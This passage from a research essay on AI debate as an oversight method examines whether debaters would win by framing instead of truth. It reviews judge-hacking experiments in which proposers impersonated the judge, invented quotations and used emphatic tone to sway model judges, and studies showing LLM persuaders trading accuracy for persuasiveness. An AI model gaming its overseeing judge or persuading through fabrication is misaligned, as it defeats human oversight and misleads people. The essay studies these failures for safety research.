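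Without a critic, stronger selection by the proposer led to worse solutions on the programming problems, even as the judge's approval rose. On the visual puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so optimising against a weak judge does not always make answers worse. Adding a critic reduced the overfitting where it occurred.

Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles. On formal proofs, it raised the proposer's win rate but lowered the accuracy of the chosen solutions. The extra turn may have let proposers talk the judge out of valid criticism, but the experiment didn't establish this. To check whether debate helped only because it used more text, the group gave proposers working alone a similar amount of extra thinking. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but extra thinking helped more on proofs.

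More surprisingly, selecting the critic's most effective critiques made no detectable difference to solution accuracy. An ordinary critic provided nearly all the benefit. This result doesn't support the assumption behind the case for self-play, that each side improves because its opponent does. But it is only weak evidence against that assumption, because the estimates were too noisy to reveal small gains and the problems may have been too easy for a better critic to matter.

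In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, proposers trained against a fixed critic did no better than proposers with no critic. Best-of-n chooses speeches separately for each problem, whereas a model in training can learn what a fixed critic tends to miss and use it on the next one. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot detect tricks that training would spread from one question to another. A frame that works on many topics would be such a trick.

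*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on code and logic without training the debaters. Debate improved the judge's verdicts only when the critic was better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than the judge working alone. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening stance, and later rebuttals neither helped nor hurt. For a question such as whether to ban homeschooling, people have no agreed way to establish that a critic is better at this than the judge.

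### A protocol that the models failed to learn

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models (one to eight billion parameters) to play prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks a claim about a story into simpler claims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim on which the estimator seems badly wrong and breaks that down too. They continue until a stronger language model can check what remains.

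Guan and Hou write that their models converged on strategies that exploit the estimator or convey nothing useful, but their measurements mostly show a failure to learn. The prover barely changed from its starting model and its average reward stayed near or below zero, while the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate, the simpler claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator kept giving probabilities close to 50%.

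The rewards also came from the stronger model's labels rather than a judge's decision, so the experiment gives little evidence about judge hacking. The result is more relevant to the theory that an opponent would make framing useless. A proof that honest play is the best strategy offers little protection if training never finds that strategy. Guan and Hou see a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can learn, but they acknowledge that small models, shallow debates and noisy labels probably contributed.

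### Four kinds of learned behaviour

The behaviours in these experiments fall roughly into four kinds.

| Kind | What debaters did | How judges responded |
|---|---|---|
| Better considerations | Quoted more of the story, and identified skipped steps and unjustified claims | Found real gaps convincing, and became somewhat more accurate on reading questions |
| Emphasis and tone | Wrote at length, used bold type and capitals, and exaggerated the importance of flaws | Favoured long critiques in almost every unrestricted debate, and rejected correct work after harsh ones |
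| Disputes over wording | Raised ambiguities in what the problem asked | Gave them some votes but rarely a majority |
| Fabrication | Invented quotations and errors, and wrote commentary in the judge's name | Often believed bluffs when weakened, and approved wrong solutions when no critic replied |

The kinds overlap, since a critic can describe a real error in capital letters. The researchers mostly identified these behaviours by examining transcripts, without measuring how many wins each one produced. The table therefore shows what debaters learned to do, but only roughly which behaviours helped them win.

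Emphasis and tone come closest to the definition of framing exploitation, because they changed verdicts without adding a relevant consideration. They are also crude. A human judge would notice capital letters and might well hold them against the debater. These experiments did not examine whether training would find subtler devices once judges had learned to ignore the crude ones.

Disputes over wording look more like reframing, because the critic tries to change what the judge takes the question to be. They mostly failed in mathematics, where convention usually settles what a problem means and the judge can work through the solution. A debate about homeschooling has neither safeguard. Much of the disagreement is about whether "harm" includes a narrow education, or whether "freedom" means the parents' or the child's. Disputing the wording could be much more effective there, and it could also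 be a good argument.

Fabrication fits the worry about framing least well, since an opponent can expose an invented quotation by producing the real one.

### Why a trick may be easier to learn than a skill

Kenton and colleagues also repeated their training with a fifth of the problems. The model that learned from reference answers did much better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones. The gap was much smaller for the model that learned from the judge without a critic. They infer that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics. A judge's mistakes may be similar from one problem to the next, while each mathematical skill helps with only some problems.

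The same difference could favour framing. A habit of opening with a loss or naming a victim could help in debates about both homeschooling and rent control, so more debates would reinforce it than would reinforce a good point about homeschooling. This adds to the selection argument, which was mainly about how speeches vary within a single debate. However, O'Keefe and Hoeken's review found that such devices have inconsistent effects on people, so the advantage depends on the judge responding to them consistently. The proposer that impersonated the judge in nearly all its solutions shows that a model judge can have a weakness that can be exploited almost everywhere.

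A further experiment suggests that honest persuasion can be hard to learn. Kenton and colleagues kept the solutions fixed and trained only the critic, using reference answers. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy. A debater may therefore identify the consideration that should decide a question and still get little reward for raising it.

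In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the proposer learned to hack the judge faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions instead of scoring one at a time. This was because the judge's preferences between solutions depended on more than correctness. Many debates on value questions would end in the same kind of choice between two sides, although this experiment was not a debate, because neither solution came with a reply to the other.

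### What the experiments leave untested

No published experiment appears to have trained debaters to win on value questions. The nearest work, *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026), measures which values AI-generated debates express, but its debaters follow a prompt to argue an assigned side and receive no reward for winning. Kenton and colleagues consider the most critical open question to be whether the benefits of debate extend beyond checkable answers.

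The judges are a second limitation. People judged some of the debates in the 2024 study of persuasive debaters, but every team that trained debaters used language models as judges. A model's bias toward long answers or bold type may have no close counterpart in people, who might respond more strongly to a description of a loss.

None of the teams measured framing separately from the considerations. Higher judge accuracy can't replace that measurement, because a debater can supply better evidence and a more slanted description in the same speech.

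Even a successful result in mathematics may be weaker evidence about value questions. Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, provided the proposer's opening solution becomes more accurate, but on a value question that opening answer could itself be slanted. The proposer and critic are also the same model. The researchers leave the effects of debate training on sycophancy, persuasion and deception to future work.

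For tasks without clear answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest checking the results against a more powerful judge that isn't used in training. Such a judge might catch bluffs that a weaker one misses. But if both judges favored the same framing, their agreement would make the training look successful.

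## Whether framing still moves judges when the other side replies

Political scientists have studied a version of this question. Early experiments on emphasis framing usually showed people one frame or none, although voters normally hear from both sides. Some researchers suspected that this design exaggerated the power of framing, so they began showing the same person competing frames.

### When people hear both frames

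Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, asked survey respondents whether they would let a hate group hold a political rally. Of those reminded that free speech is important, 85% said yes, compared with 45% of those reminded of the risk of violence. When respondents were given both reminders, their answers followed their existing principles more closely.

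On a value question, a verdict that agrees with the judge's own principles may be the closest substitute for a correct answer. But that agreement could also mean that the judge learned nothing from either side, as Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory predicts when persuaders can offer any interpretation they like.

*Political Preference Formation* (Druckman, 2004) tested equivalency framing with problems like the disease problem. Some participants read one wording and then the opposite one, and others discussed the problem in groups whose members had read different wordings. Both greatly reduced the framing effects and sometimes removed them. An opponent can always answer an equivalency frame with the opposite wording, because an equivalent description exists by definition, but an emphasis frame may have no equally appealing rival.

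Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, examined emphasis framing among adults and college students on two issues, the management of urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They wrote a strong and a weak frame for each side of each issue, then randomly assigned people to different combinations of frames. On urban growth, the strong frames were the protection of open space and the economic cost of limiting development. The weak ones were a sense of community and doubts about whether voters were competent to decide.

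Chong and Druckman found that two strong frames on opposite sides roughly cancelled out, leaving people with opinions close to those of people who had seen no frame. When people saw a strong frame and an opposing weak one, the strong frame usually had more influence, and repeating the weak frame did little to change that. They concluded that a frame's qualities matter more than how often people hear it, and that competition changes the influence of framing but doesn't eliminate it.

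A strong frame here is only one that persuades its audience, which the researchers established by testing the frames on other people beforehand. Such a frame can rest on exaggeration or fear, while a sound argument can be a weak frame. For example, if a ballot measure really is too technical for most voters to assess, that is a reason not to put it to a vote, but voters may not like hearing it. Competition between frames therefore rewards the side with the more appealing frame available, which may not be the side with the better case.

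The frames in these experiments also appeared side by side, and neither speaker answered the other, as a debater could.

### A direct test with AI debates

Liu and colleagues ran the closest test of framing in AI debate so far. They built debates from four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had found suspicious. The judges read two openings that set out facts, two arguments and two rebuttals, but not the story itself, and then decided which accusation was right. Each person judged one debate and earned a small bonus for a correct verdict. The researchers recruited 400 people online and analysed the verdicts of 369, after excluding those who failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast.

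Of the 68 debates, four were plain. In the other 64, a language model rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four devices. The culprit's accuser used the device in half of those 64 and the innocent suspect's accuser in the other half, so the researchers could separate the effect of the device from the effect of arguing the correct side.

| Device | What the rewritten speeches did | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval |
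|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept organising the case around facts from the opening | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacy | Relied on one faulty pattern of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used legal or technical language that added no substance | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Made the case at greater length, with an extra supporting reason | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
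| All four together | | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The shift was statistically significant when the results for all devices were pooled. With only about 75 people judging each device, the study was too small to show a significant effect for any single one or to tell whether some work better than others.

Longer speeches had the largest estimated effect of any device, but they fit the definition of framing exploitation least well. They contained an additional reason, so part of their advantage may have come from relevant content.

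Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used a device and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. The pooled shift of 8.6 points is half the difference. In the plain debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker, so compared with plain speech, the devices seem to have helped second speakers a great deal and first speakers not at all. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so their figure could easily be ten points too high or too low, and the difference between first and second speakers may be due to chance. Still, the experiment is better evidence that judges respond to the devices than that a debater in either position would gain by using one.

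### An opponent that answers only the points

The other side replied in these debates, but its replies were restricted. The researchers instructed the model to answer the opponent's planned points and ignore the opponent's wording. When they rewrote one side's speeches, they left the other side's unchanged. Nobody told the judge that the jargon added nothing or that a third explanation was possible.

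The experiment therefore matches a framer against a plain speaker. The earlier game of framing and exposing used an invented figure of nine points for this pairing, and the measured shift is close to that. But the game's outcome depended on how often a framer wins once the opponent exposes the frame, and Liu and colleagues did not test an opponent who does so.

Their data hint that framing sways judges less when they notice which side is using it. After giving a verdict, each judge said whether either side had seemed biased and, if so, which. Of the 297 people who read a manipulated debate, 30% identified the side using the device and 11% identified the device itself. Those who identified the side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% among everyone else.

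This may not show that noticing a device protects a judge. The questions came after the verdict, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Spotting the right side also made little difference to accuracy, since 52% of the judges who did so were correct, compared with 51% of the others. Almost half of the judges who read plain debates also reported bias, so many people were evidently reacting to something other than the devices. Even if recognition did cause the drop to 48%, that figure is close to the 50% below which framing stops helping a debater, and with only 88 judges in the group, the true value could be above or below 50%.

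### Speeches selected on models and read by people

Liu and colleagues screened the manipulated speeches before showing them to people. Six language models judged every debate, and the researchers kept a manipulated version only if it moved at least one model towards the side using the device and none away. They regenerated the rest until they passed. Unscreened speeches would probably have had a smaller effect on people.

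The screening also makes the experiment more relevant to training, because it works much like a mild form of best-of-n against a panel of model judges. The speeches that passed also moved human judges, so if developers train debaters with model judges, what the debaters learn might carry over to people. It is unclear how much the screening contributed, since nobody compared screened with unscreened speeches. The debaters were also instructed to use the devices rather than learning to use them through training.

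The task left judges especially exposed to presentation, since a judge who can't tell which case is stronger has little reason to resist a confident style. Judges named the culprit about 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Those whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive or opportunity. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the same speeches contained useful evidence for judges who looked for it. Judges of a value question have no physical evidence to examine, though they may have firm principles to rely on instead.

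Speaking order had a larger apparent effect than any device. When the culprit's accuser spoke first, 63% of judges were right, compared with 41% when the accuser spoke second. In plain debates the gap was wider, 75% against 32%. This result comes from four stories, each with a fixed order, so the first speaker may have had the easier case in most of them. That explanation is a little less likely because the six models chose the first speaker in only 9 of their 24 verdicts on plain debates. Model judges in some other debate experiments have leaned towards the second speaker. A debater that learned from a model judge how to use its place in the order might therefore learn tactics that don't work on people.

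### What an opponent's reply protects

Experiments comparing debate with a single adviser suggest that a reply helps, although they did not vary the framing. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged factual claims before and after reading arguments by GPT-4o, which had access to relevant sources. They could question the debaters over three rounds.

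| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | about 56% |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges somewhat more accurate.

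The opponent mainly protected judges who were already right. Among mainstream judges who began with the correct answer, about 13% abandoned it after a debate and 36% after a consultancy. A lone consultant who argued against a judge's correct answer succeeded about half the time. Debate had no comparable advantage in correcting mistakes. When judges were wrong and highly confident, consultancy corrected 42% of them and debate corrected 33%, though the difference could be due to chance.

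Judges changed their answers less often after debates than after consultancies, which partly fits the theory that competing interpretations leave people where they started. But a larger share of the changes were in the right direction, so the second debater did more than keep judges from changing their minds. These debates concerned facts, and the debaters could cite scientific papers, which may explain why judges could tell some interpretations from others. In a dispute between liberty and safety, a second debater might still keep judges from being swayed by framing but not improve their answers.

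Rahman and colleagues also used two language models to label the debaters' styles of persuasion. According to these labels, debaters presented conflicting evidence on about two thirds of the claims and rarely used stories, rapport or appeals to empathy. The debaters were GPT-4o, asked to make evidence-based arguments. They had not been trained with a reward for winning, which could change their style.

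In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues deliberately recruited many judges who started with a false belief. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments. For instance, someone who believed that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed might misjudge a claim about American policy towards them in the 1970s. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the true claim and another for the false one, in three short turns each.

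Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, after consultancy. This comparison somewhat overstates debate's advantage, because the debate group began lower and had more room to improve. The percentages imply 92 judges, too few to show that the final 57.6% is better than chance. Judges asked afterwards about a different claim on the same topic were right 58.4% of the time, which may mean that what they learned carried over, but this result was not statistically significant either.

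Each debater in this experiment had to argue consistently from a single general position, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft did exist. The researchers wanted this rule to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous language or drifting towards agreement. It also prevents debaters from changing what the question means halfway through, so the improvement may depend partly on the rule blocking some kinds of reframing.

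### How judges went wrong in earlier experiments

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, where no opponent replies. Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of the errors in debates between people to mistakes by the honest debater, which more skilled debaters should avoid. But they attributed 52% of the errors in human consultancies to obscured evidence, a problem that more skill should make worse.

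That analysis was encouraging because it linked debate's failures to a lack of skill. But it concerned reading comprehension, where an honest debater can correct a mistake by quoting the right passage. A frame that still sways judges after a competent reply is a different problem from a lack of skill. In Liu and colleagues' debates, both sides had to score highly on a quality rubric, and the devices still shifted verdicts.

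Kenton, Siegel and their co-authors found in 2024 that model judges accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy, across a wider range of tasks. Debate compared less well with a judge answering the question unaided. According to Carro and colleagues, when the judge could already see everything the debaters could, debate helped little and sometimes reduced accuracy. Judges of value questions often have the same information as the debaters, so these earlier results give less reason to expect an opponent to help them.

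### A second argument weakens the pull of the first answer

People may also lean towards an answer because they trust the system that gave it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this in a simpler setting than debate, telling evaluators that a language model was usually but not always right. In one experiment, people grew more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

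In another experiment, described in more detail in the 2025 preprint, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people hard questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The model's own answer was right on three-quarters of the questions. Half of the participants read arguments the model had written for both answers before they questioned it freely.

Reading both arguments reduced the influence of the model's answer by about a third. A person who began undecided would move to about 74% confidence in that answer after seeing both arguments, compared with 83% without them. People who saw both were also more accurate when the model was wrong. But overall accuracy did not clearly improve, at 73% with the arguments and 69% without. Someone who always accepted the model's answer would have scored 75%.

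A second argument can therefore reduce misplaced trust, but also some well-placed trust. Framing could have a similar problem, because a judge whom an opponent has made suspicious of every vivid description may discount the ones that draw attention to something important as well as the misleading ones. In this experiment, though, the model did not write its arguments as replies to each other and was not rewarded for making them persuasive. According to the published abstract, the null results apply only to the simple methods tested.

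### What juries do to a shared lean

Carro and colleagues obtained their best human results by combining verdicts that judges had given individually. When they took a simple majority of several judges, accuracy rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% afterwards. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In groups that talked after reading the debate, discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the conversation and 62.2% after it.

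Voting helps when jurors make different mistakes, but it amplifies the effect of a frame that pulls them all the same way. Suppose that two sides are evenly matched and a frame raises each juror's chance of voting for the side that uses it from 50% to 58.6%, as in Liu and colleagues' pooled estimate. If the jurors decide independently, the majority of a three-person jury will favour that side 63% of the time, and the majority of a seven-person jury will do so 68% of the time. Voting amplifies a slight lean towards the truth in the same way.

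Weighting votes by confidence carries a similar risk. Among the individual human judges Carro and colleagues pooled, those who gave a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall. But in Liu and colleagues' experiment, judges who chose either of the top two confidence ratings were right less than half the time. Each additional point of confidence went with 19% higher odds of choosing the side that used a device, though this result was barely statistically significant. If frames make people more confident as well as more favourable, a confidence-weighted vote gives the most weight to the jurors the frame has persuaded.

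Juries of language models did not show the gains that humans did. Voting produced no significant improvement, and adding judges did not help. When the researchers required three copies of the same model to agree, accuracy after deliberation fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority switched sides more than half the time, while those in the majority rarely did. Deliberation helped only panels of seven that mixed different models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different simulated backgrounds, so the experiment does not separate the effect of mixing models from that of mixing backgrounds.

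### Model judges respond unevenly

Model judges are not interchangeable with people or with each other. In the COVID-19 experiment, GPT-4o and the human judge were each right about 70% of the time, but they agreed on about 68% of debates.

The effect of debate on a model judge varies widely. In Carro and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a general belief about the topic, debates pushed it slightly further towards that belief, whether the belief was true or false. Models that started with the right answers had little to gain, but this cannot explain why some became worse.

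Sensitivity to presentation varies just as much, judging by the six models that Liu and colleagues used for screening. Each model read 32 debates in which a device supported the suspect that the model had rejected in the plain version. The table shows how often each model then switched.

| Model judge | Switched to the side using the device |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 of 32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23 of 32 |
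| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 of 32 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 16 of 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 4 of 32 |

These totals overstate how sensitive the models are in general, because the researchers kept only debates in which at least one model switched. The comparison between models is more informative. Stronger models did not always switch less, since GPT-5.4 switched more often than GPT-4.1 Mini.

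Most models changed their verdicts on nearly every version of one story and on few versions of another. GPT-5.4 changed its verdict every time it could in two stories and never in a third. Perhaps the plain debate had left it nearly undecided in the first two, so any extra push was enough. If so, a developer who tested a judge only on clear-cut cases could miss most of its sensitivity to framing.

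Two versions of the same device could also have very different effects. In a story about a stolen school trophy, one set of speeches in professional-sounding jargon moved one model towards the innocent suspect. A second set, written to the same specification, moved all five models that had originally named the culprit. A debater that tried both versions in training would be rewarded far more for the second.

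There is also evidence about moral choices, which may not have right answers as detective stories do. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave language models and Americans the same realistic dilemmas. The models preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", so they could reverse their advice when rewording the question swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". People did not show this bias. The researchers compared versions of a model with and without fine-tuning, and concluded that both biases probably come from the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot.

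Nobody argued the other side in that experiment, and its models are now several generations old. If a current judge had the same lean, an opponent could restate the question, but the judge would still have to answer some version of it. Answering "no" to "Should the city permit the rally?" has the opposite result from answering "no" to "Should the city ban the rally?", so the lean would favour one debater before either had spoken. Debaters would then have a reason to influence the wording of the final question if they could.

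## What makes language models persuasive on policy and moral questions

How much debaters would rely on framing depends partly on what else persuades judges. If people respond more to facts than to frames, training might push debaters towards facts. Researchers have compared these methods in large experiments where language models tried to change people's minds about politics. In nearly all of these experiments, nobody argued the other side, so they resemble consultancy more than debate.

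### Comparing ways to make a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Nineteen language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues in text conversations of two to ten turns. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and afterwards. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between people a model tried to persuade and a control group.

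| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 8.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Using a reward model to choose replies, open models | 7.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Using a reward model to choose replies, commercial models | 9.8 points | 0.6 points |
| Giving the model personal information | 8.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Ten times more computing power in initial training (predicted) | 10.6 points | 1.6 points |

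Later training seems to matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, more than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

Conversation also made models more persuasive. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more than the message did. A debate judge usually reads prepared speeches and cannot reply, so a debater may be less persuasive than these conversations were.

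Personal information made little difference. The researchers put a person's views into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included personal data, and gave the reward model details such as age and political party. No method added more than one point. Other researchers have emphasised the power of personalisation, including Francesco Salvi and his co-authors, who had GPT-4 debate people and gave it personal data about some of them. If the smaller estimate is right, a debater loses little persuasiveness when it has no information about its judge.

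### Rewarding replies that change minds

Of the methods measured, the reward model in these experiments is the closest to training on people's verdicts. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved. It learned to predict that movement from the conversation up to a given point. In new conversations, the persuading model generated 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model selected the one it predicted would persuade most.

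This is best-of-n selection using a score based on human reactions. As in debate training, the score did not include accuracy or fairness. Unlike a trained debater, the persuading model did not learn from one conversation to the next and never faced an opponent.

Selecting replies with a reward model made a small Llama model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, raising its effect from roughly six points to nine. Commercial models gained much less. The researchers suspect that these models' replies varied less, so the reward model had less to choose from. That explanation would fit the selection argument, in which the gain depends on how much the options differ.

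Imitation worked less well. When the researchers fine-tuned open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, persuasion barely changed.

It is less clear what the reward model selected for. With it, the open models made 1.15 more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained, or 15%. The share could be larger if the first few claims in a conversation persuade more than later ones. But much of the gain probably came from something else, such as which facts the model chose, how it ordered them or how it described the issue. The study did not separate these possibilities, so it does not show how much of the gain came from framing.

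The reward model also selected only among replies written under the same prompt, so it could pick the best story from a model told to tell stories but could not make that model switch to statistics. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore expect selecting across prompts to produce larger gains.

### Facts compared with moral reframing

The prompts allow a more direct comparison of facts and frames. One told the model only to be as persuasive as possible, and another told it to present plenty of facts and evidence. Others called for stories, appeals to what most people think, or deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out a person's views before arguing. A moral reframing prompt told the model to connect its position with the person's core values.

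The facts prompt did best, moving people 10.6 points, 2.3 more than the basic prompt. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

Moral reframing is a kind of emphasis framing, so its poor result counts against the expectation that training would favour frames. A debater that used it on every topic would probably win less often than one that supplied evidence. But a trained debater could use moral frames only on the topics where they work, and an average across hundreds of issues is weak evidence about those cases. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that their result applies only to these strategies as language models carried them out.

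The choice of facts can also frame an issue. A model that answers a question about policing with burglary figures makes safety the central issue, even if no one told it to reframe the question. With the facts prompt, the model could choose which facts to present, so the comparison is partly between explicit and implicit appeals to values.

The researchers found that models tended to be more persuasive under prompts that led them to make more claims. The correlation was 0.77, but this estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99). In a broader analysis, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions and 75% among the commercial models. The researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims, so other effects of the prompts could have contributed to persuasion.

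*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from conversations with voters. Models argued for one of the two leading candidates in the American, Canadian or Polish election, and shifted people's preferences more than typical video advertisements do. According to Nature Asia (2025), facts and evidence, such as arguments about policy, persuaded more than arguments about the candidates' personal qualities. Lin and colleagues also tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics, and about a third of the overall effect lasted more than a month.

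Focusing on policy instead of personality is a choice of emphasis, because a speaker who wants voters to compare tax plans rather than characters is choosing what the election should be about. The result therefore supports the use of evidence, but it also shows that what a model emphasises affects how well it persuades.

### Why champion debaters persuaded less

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, examined the role of information by comparing language models with skilled people, including 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Each member of the public then talked with either a skilled person or a model, so the models and skilled people never argued against each other.

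The models moved opinions by about 13.9 points, and none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their earlier conversations. The researchers also tested models that had to write messages about as long as a debater's and wait about as long as a debater would before sending them.

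| Persuader | Average words per message | Claims per conversation | Points less persuasive than unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | about 3 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | about 5 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | about 12 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | about 37 | |

The limits removed the models' advantage over the coached debaters. They also lowered people's ratings of the arguments' strength and of their own learning by about 12 points each, and their ratings of how well they felt understood by about seven. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion.

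Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the models persuade better mainly because they can supply more information. But the restricted models made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and persuaded no better, which suggests that the number of claims is not the only factor. The debaters' claims must have been more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose or worded them better. The experiment also limited length and speed together, so it cannot show which limit mattered more.

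The experiment also did not compare facts with frames in AI persuasion, because every model that discussed policy was instructed to provide information. The conversations with human persuaders are slightly more informative. In 71% of them, the persuader reported relying less on facts than on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts.

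Debate would remove much of the advantage that comes from volume. Two copies of the same model write equally fast and usually have the same word limit, so neither can win just by writing more. They can still vary which claims they include and how they describe them. More of the competition could then shift to framing, as in the earlier example where considerations varied little between speeches. A word limit would not eliminate claims, though. The restricted models partly compensated by writing more densely, making about one claim per 29 words, compared with one per 52 without the limits.

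The researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Because judges give their verdicts right after a debate, training would reward a debater for the initial shift, including the large part that later fades.

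What persuades people also depends on the outcome researchers measure. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded people to give about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional canvassers did. It did so by explaining what a donation achieves. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at prompting political action. Evidence about what changes opinions may therefore be an imperfect guide to what wins a forced choice between two sides.

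### What happened to accuracy

Persuasive models gave people more information, but a smaller share of it was accurate. In the 2025 experiments, a language model with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a smaller sample.

The facts prompt, which increased persuasion the most, also caused the largest drop in accuracy. With that prompt, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Selection by the reward model lowered the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

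Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and other settings. Persuasion would rise from an average of 9.4 points to 15.9, the number of claims per conversation from 5.6 to 22.5, and the share of claims that are inaccurate from 16% to 30%. These figures imply nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

False claims do not seem to have caused the gains. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but the model became no more persuasive. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, inaccurate ones gave no extra advantage. The errors look like a side effect of trying to produce many facts. Persuasion does not always come at the expense of accuracy. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations made the open models' claims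 more accurate without making the models less persuasive.

False claims can persist as a side effect if nobody penalises them, and the people in these experiments rarely did. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. A human judge without an opposing debater's help would therefore be a weak check on accuracy, even on questions with factual answers.

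One side may also make more errors than the other. In all three countries where Lin and colleagues studied elections, models supporting the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted by Nature Asia, attribute this to imbalances in what models "know", which persist even when the models are told to be truthful. Two copies of one model might therefore be equally skilled debaters but have more accurate facts available for one side than the other.

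### Changing the value frame but not the facts

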